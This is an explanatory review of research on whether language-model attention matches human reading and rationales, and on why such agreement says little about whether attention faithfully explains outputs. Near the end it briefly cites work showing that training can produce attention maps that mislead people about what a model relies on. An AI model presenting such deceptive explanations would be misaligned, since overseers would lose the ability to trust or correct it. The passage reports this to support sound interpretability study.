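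These tests may miss some effects of tuning. When the researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or a request for a paraphrase before the sentences, attention within the sentence changed more in the tuned models than in the base models, especially in deeper layers. The participants were simply reading, so the study can't show whether tuned models would better match people who were following an instruction.

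### Models trained on images

People learn language partly through what they see, so a model trained on images might read text more like people do. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* tests this by comparing language models with vision-language versions built from them. The researchers gave both versions only text and used the same recordings of native readers. They fitted the regression to four of the five articles and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each article had been the test article.

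| Text model and vision-language version | Better at predicting regressions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | Vision-language | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B | Vision-language | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B and Idefics2-8B | No significant difference | 0.171 |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-VL-2B | Vision-language | 0.021 |

The differences are small. For the smallest pair, R² rose by 0.0015. The p-values come from comparisons across 51 readers of the same 148 sentences, so they show that the difference was consistent across readers, not that it would hold for other texts.

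Images may not be the cause, because the vision-language versions had also trained on large amounts of additional text. Idefics2's developers made only limited adjustments to the original Mistral model, and its attention remained closest to that of its text-only counterpart. These smaller changes could explain why Idefics2 showed no gain.

Sinks are another possible cause for the DeepSeek pair, because a model that gives most of its attention to one word has less left to distinguish the others. The researchers removed attention to the first word when they compared the models with each other, but they do not describe doing so before predicting regressions. However, they found the same advantage for Qwen2-VL-7B and DeepSeek-VL when they replaced attention with the models' internal vectors. This makes sinks a less likely explanation and also means the advantage is not specific to attention.

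### Which models researchers have tested

The decoders in these studies date from 2019 to 2024: GPT-2, the first three generations of Llama, early Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek models, Phi 1.5 and Qwen2. The largest model compared with eye movements was LLaMA 65B. Gao and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only against brain activity.

None of the studies covers a model released in 2025 or 2026. They also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Closed models such as ChatGPT are missing because Gao and colleagues could not obtain their attention weights.

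Little evidence exists about individual heads in these decoders. The word-level studies average the heads of each layer. The studies of regressions give every head its own coefficient but report only the combined prediction, so one head could account for most of a layer's score, or many could each contribute a little. Testing each head on new sentences, with corrections for position and attention sinks, would show which is the case.

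## Why does agreement with people say little about faithfulness?

Agreement scores compare attention weights with a human reference, such as marked words or reading times, and don't use the model's output. Suppose a researcher replaced the part of a classifier that turns its final vector into a label with one that always outputs "negative". The predictions would no longer depend on the text, but the attention weights would stay the same, and so would token F1, AUPRC and the correlation with gaze. These scores therefore can't show whether the words with the most attention affected the output.

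### Four possible combinations

Suppose four models all correctly classify the review "A wonderful film, 8/10." as positive. An annotator marks only "wonderful" as the reason.

| What the output depends on | Where attention is highest | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | "wonderful" | Yes | Yes |
| "8/10" | "wonderful" | Yes | No |
| "film" | "film" | No | Yes |
| "wonderful" | the full stop | No | No |

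In the second model, changing "8/10" to "2/10" would reverse the prediction, while changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would make almost no difference. Its attention map would still match the annotator's marks perfectly. The third model has learned a coincidence in its training data, where people who wrote "film" rather than "movie" left better reviews. Its map would score badly against human marks but would help a developer find the problem.

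*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, some groups of words appear mostly with one label. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one of these words appears, without comparing the two sentences. A faithful map would then highlight that word alone, whereas annotators had to mark words in both sentences.

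Human marks are an especially poor guide when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because an explanation method has to work for incorrect predictions too. If a model calls the review above negative, a faithful map should show which words led to that error. The annotator marked the words that make the review positive, so a more faithful map may score lower.

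### Why a large weight can have little influence

One possible cause of the mismatch in the second model is that earlier layers mix information between tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "wonderful" may contain information from "8/10", so a large weight on that position could pass on the score rather than the adjective.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to the vectors inside BERT. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell with every layer, though it usually remained the largest single contribution. They could usually identify a position's original token from its vector, but less reliably in later layers.

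The size of the vectors matters too. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, an attention head's output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the head's final transformation. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to the sum. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 4. Their contributions have lengths of 0.3 and 1.2, so the token with half the weight contributes four times as much.

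Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. This explains how the separator can receive so much attention in the middle layers yet have little effect. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, so weight and length don't systematically cancel, but a map of weights still omits the differences in length.

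Across BERT's vocabulary, rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights averaged over all heads were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through the vectors. Readers also spend less time on common words, so multiplying each weight by its vector's length might improve the match with gaze. But the adjusted score still describes one step inside the network, and later layers may not use that step's output.

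A third problem is that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The head outputs their weighted average, which is 2 with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and also with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first map puts most of the weight on the middle token, while the second puts most of it on the other two.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output in any head once the text has enough tokens. In BERT-base, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so in general infinitely many sets of weights give the same output for texts of more than 65 tokens. They then removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. The correlation between raw and effective attention fell as texts got longer, and the peak on separators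 that raw attention has in the middle layers was absent from effective attention.

This problem affects whole film reviews and long articles, but it hardly affects the eye-tracking studies that use single sentences, because most sentences have far fewer than 65 tokens. Attention can also still be defended despite the proof, since the model did compute one particular set of weights, even if others would have worked just as well.

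### The experiments of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words that matter to the output. Their main model was a bidirectional recurrent network with one attention layer on top. They trained it on ten datasets for classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with its leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output after they deleted the word. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the researchers report the two classes separately, the table shows both values as a range.

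| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, words processed separately | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
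| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The match was much closer in a simpler network that processed every word separately before the attention layer. This is good evidence that mixing between words causes much of the mismatch, because each weight in the simpler network applies to a single word.

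Jain and Wallace then changed the trained network's attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when one word originally had a large weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the predictions were practically the same.

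Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention often did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes indicate diabetes very reliably, so the network needs to attend to them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out has limits. Neither score is a true record of what the network used. A long text also contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers tau even if attention ranks the important words correctly. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which generally matched each other much better than attention matched either.

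Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identified the important vectors at the attention layer, after any mixing of information between words. This is an easier test than whether it identified the important input words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted label changed.

Their first models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it left the label unchanged in about 86 to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic.

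To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 of their models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In many cases, though, both rankings required removing a large part of the text.

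The amount of mixing again made a large difference. Labels changed after fewer removals when a word's vector contained information only from its neighbours, and after even fewer when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, and sometimes better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy but not useless indicator of importance.

### The reply

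Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other scores but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that a researcher inserts afterwards are not weights the network would have produced. The search for altered weights was also very flexible. To reproduce a single number for each film review, Jain and Wallace could adjust the weight of every word separately, and the average review had 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not make it false.

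The first check was whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news-related datasets, giving every word the same weight barely lowered the F1 score for classification (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so we can learn little about attention in general from changing the weights on these datasets. The drop was larger on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between these ordinary networks. It is less surprising that very different weights can give the same prediction when ordinary retraining can produce such weights too.

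Their main experiment trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, it minimised:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more weight on changing the network's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks that classified about as well as the originals but had clearly different attention. However, the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

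They then tested whether the new weights were as useful as the old ones by training a simple network that processes every word separately and combines the results using weights from another source. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
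| The original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original attention was a much better guide than the imitation, so the original weights do contain information about which words are useful for the task.

This is weaker than evidence of faithfulness, because the test never checks which words the original network used. If the second model in the "8/10" example supplied the weights, they would point the simple network to "wonderful" and help it classify the review, even though the second model had relied on the score. The earlier test in which researchers gave BERT words in order of gaze had the same problem.

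The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist and warned researchers against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They said attention could still be useful as a plausible explanation, which would need testing with people.

Later results show that the outcome depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different attention on either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adding a training objective based on predicting hidden words made alternative weights harder to find. On the hockey and baseball posts, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 14 points in an ordinary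 network and by 66 points in one with the added objective. Attention that is hard to replace matters to the output, but the weights may still fall on positions that contain information from other words.

The three studies from 2019 mostly used recurrent networks and tested only the final attention layer, and none tested a transformer. A transformer has many more heads and mixes tokens at every layer, so there is no reason to expect its raw attention to be more faithful. Researchers have proposed ways to improve it, including the vector lengths and effective attention described above. *Order in the Court* (2021) also cites a more basic question from Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, which is why researchers try to make attention faithful when saliency methods already exist. Saliency methods directly measure the effect of the input on the output, whereas attention describes a step in between.

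Some researchers still use attention as an explanation but test its faithfulness separately. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention is one explanation among several. It then removes the sentences that receive the most attention in legal cases to see whether the model's predictions change.

### Training attention to match people

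If more plausible attention were also more faithful, training attention to resemble human marks should improve both properties. It might also make the model more accurate. Three studies trained attention on human signals, but only one measured plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two versions of a network on 1,800 film reviews. Both gave each sentence a weight and used the weighted sum to classify the review. One was trained only on the reviews' labels, and the other was also trained on which sentences people had marked as reasons for the label. On 200 test reviews, the second version was 90% accurate and the first 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

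Online workers then saw each review twice, once with each version's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the highlights that better supported the label. They preferred the version trained on human marks for 43% of reviews and the ordinary version for 20%, and judged the two equal for the rest. They also preferred the ordinary version's highlights to randomly chosen sentences, by 57% to 16%.

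This is direct evidence of better plausibility. The workers couldn't see what either network had used, and Strout and colleagues did not test faithfulness. They also showed the workers only reviews that both networks had classified correctly.

The reviews that both versions got wrong are more revealing, though the published figures imply there were only about nine. On these, the version trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the ordinary version tended to highlight sentences that supported the right one. The ordinary version's highlights would therefore agree better with human marks for the correct label, even though they don't explain its error.

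Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence classification with human attention*, used gaze instead of marks. They trained a recurrent network to detect sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language. Between rounds of training, they adjusted its attention to match the average duration of people's fixations on each word in two eye-tracking datasets. The people had read different texts from the ones the network classified, so the network had to learn a general pattern of reading.

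With gaze data, the average F1 over seven tests rose from 60.9 to 62.7. When the researchers used word rarity instead, it rose to 61.9, so rarity alone gave more than half of the improvement. This fits the earlier finding that word length and frequency explain much of the agreement between attention and gaze. The additional gain from gaze was small but statistically significant.

This result concerns accuracy, and Barrett and colleagues did not measure plausibility or faithfulness. They illustrated the effect on attention with one example, in which the network attended less to words such as "the". Training on gaze could improve a classifier by discouraging it from relying on common words, even if its attention weights still explained individual predictions poorly.

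Mathew and colleagues measured all three properties on HateXplain. They trained BERT's last-layer attention from the marker token to match the words people had highlighted, and did the same for the attention layer of a recurrent network. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the five words with the most attention, or kept only those five.

| Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
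|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

In the recurrent network, training on highlights made attention far more plausible, raising AUPRC by almost 0.2, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got slightly worse. This is the clearest of these results showing that attention can become more plausible without becoming more faithful.

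BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well after training on them, and both faithfulness scores got worse. Eilertsen and colleagues later got a much closer match from trained attention on the same data, so the low AUPRC may partly reflect details of the training. Mathew and colleagues gave the attention target a very high weight in training because of its effect on classification. They report that raising this weight generally improved plausibility but lowered comprehensiveness.

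After BERT was trained on highlights, deleting the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered its probability by 0.500, compared with 0.436 before training. When the words with the most attention were deleted instead, the drop shrank from 0.447 to 0.424. Training therefore seems to have made BERT depend more heavily on a few words, while its attention became a slightly worse guide to which ones. But the results include no random baselines or repeated training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

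Training on highlights can still be worthwhile even if the attention map isn't faithful. Both models became slightly more accurate, and BERT showed less bias on posts that mention particular communities.

Training can hide a fault in a model. If a developer trained the third model in the "film" example to attend to "wonderful", its attention map would look better, but its output might still depend on "film". *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that training can produce attention maps that mislead people about what a model uses.

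### Weaknesses in the tests of faithfulness

A low score for faithfulness can also mislead, because erasure produces texts unlike those the model was trained on. Deleting "wonderful" from "A wonderful film" leaves a normal phrase, but deleting five words from a 23-word post often leaves broken text. The model's probability for the label may then fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words supported the label. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights for a similar reason, to avoid vectors much shorter than those produced in training.

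*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of altering the input, and developers must have trained the model on that kind of alteration or explicitly prepared it for that in some other way. By this standard, a deletion test on an ordinary classifier can't establish that its attention is faithful, however well the scores predict the effects.

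Results can also depend on which score is used. On HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* finds a correlation of only 0.41 between standard comprehensiveness and a "soft" version that uses graded word scores. AUPRC, which measures plausibility, had a correlation of −0.28 with soft comprehensiveness and 0.57 with soft sufficiency. If lower sufficiency is better, as in the standard definition, both figures mean that more plausible explanations tended to be less faithful. This resembles the ERASER result, where attention could match human marks better than LIME did but identify words that mattered less to the output.

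In the same paper, annotators rate faithfulness from 1 to 5, given a text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies because none of this information shows what the model relied on. Annotators can judge whether the highlights fit the label, but that judgment is close to a second measure of plausibility.

Researchers have recently begun to test faithfulness measures. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. If a researcher edits a model to treat Rome as the capital of France, an explanation that mentions Rome reflects the model's reasoning and one that mentions Paris does not, even though Paris sounds more sensible to a reader. A good measure should give the Rome explanation the higher score.

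All the measures that Zaman and Srivastava tested often failed to beat a random baseline on tasks that included checking facts and counting objects. These measures were for explanations written in sentences, so the result does not directly apply to deletion tests of attention maps. But it does show that a measure with a convincing definition can still fail to identify faithful explanations.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, includes new methods for evaluating highlighted words and for checking measures of faithfulness in written reasoning. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and type of explanation.

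Researchers could run a similar check on attention by training a classifier on reviews in which only a score such as "8/10" predicts the label. They would then know what the model had to use and could see whether attention maps that highlight the score do better on each test.

These weaknesses make it harder to say how unfaithful attention is, but they don't make agreement with people a better substitute, because that measure still leaves out the model's output.

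### What agreement is worth

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* accepts that plausible reasons can help people communicate, label data and come up with hypotheses. Highlights that resemble a person's choices also help an editor quickly see which sentences in a review support its rating, regardless of what the model relied on.

Treating such highlights as the model's reasons is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to question it.

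Agreement can also be some evidence of faithfulness, depending on how often unfaithful maps agree with people too. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if faithful / chance of agreement if unfaithful)

Suppose a researcher thinks a map has a 50% chance of being faithful, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of faithful maps and 70% of unfaithful maps agree with people. If the researcher then finds that this map agrees with people, the odds rise to 0.80/0.70, or 1.14 to 1, and the chance that it is faithful rises to only 53%. The table compares this with two other cases. All the percentages are invented.

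| Situation | Agreement if faithful | Agreement if unfaithful | Belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text has many clues, and people mark the obvious ones | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Only one word in the text can justify the label | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Training made attention match human marks | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The first row assumes that unfaithful maps often agree with people, which is realistic for ordinary texts. A map that gives high weight to long, rare words will match reading times fairly well and will often include the words people mark, whether or not the model's output depends on those words.

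The second row describes tasks with a single source of evidence. The diabetes notes come close, because a few words indicate the disease and changing the attention on them often changed the prediction. A model that is consistently right on such a task must be using those words in some way, so a map that highlights them is more likely to be correct. But much of the evidence that the map is correct comes from the model's accuracy. Even on these tasks, agreement can occur without the expected effect on the output. For example, RoBERTa gave a misspelling the most attention but wrongly judged the sentence to be fine.

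In the third row, agreement has no value as evidence, because training would produce it either way.

Testing more sentences does not necessarily help, because the agreements usually share a cause. A map that follows word rarity will agree with people on most sentences for the same reason, so ten agreements may provide little more evidence than one. If the ten were independent evidence, the 80% and 70% from the first row would raise the belief that the map is faithful from 50% to 79%.

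With the figures in the first row, disagreement with people would lower the belief that the map is faithful from 50% to 40%, a larger change than agreement produces. But lowering it would be a mistake for a model like the one that relied on "film", whose map disagrees with people because it is faithful.
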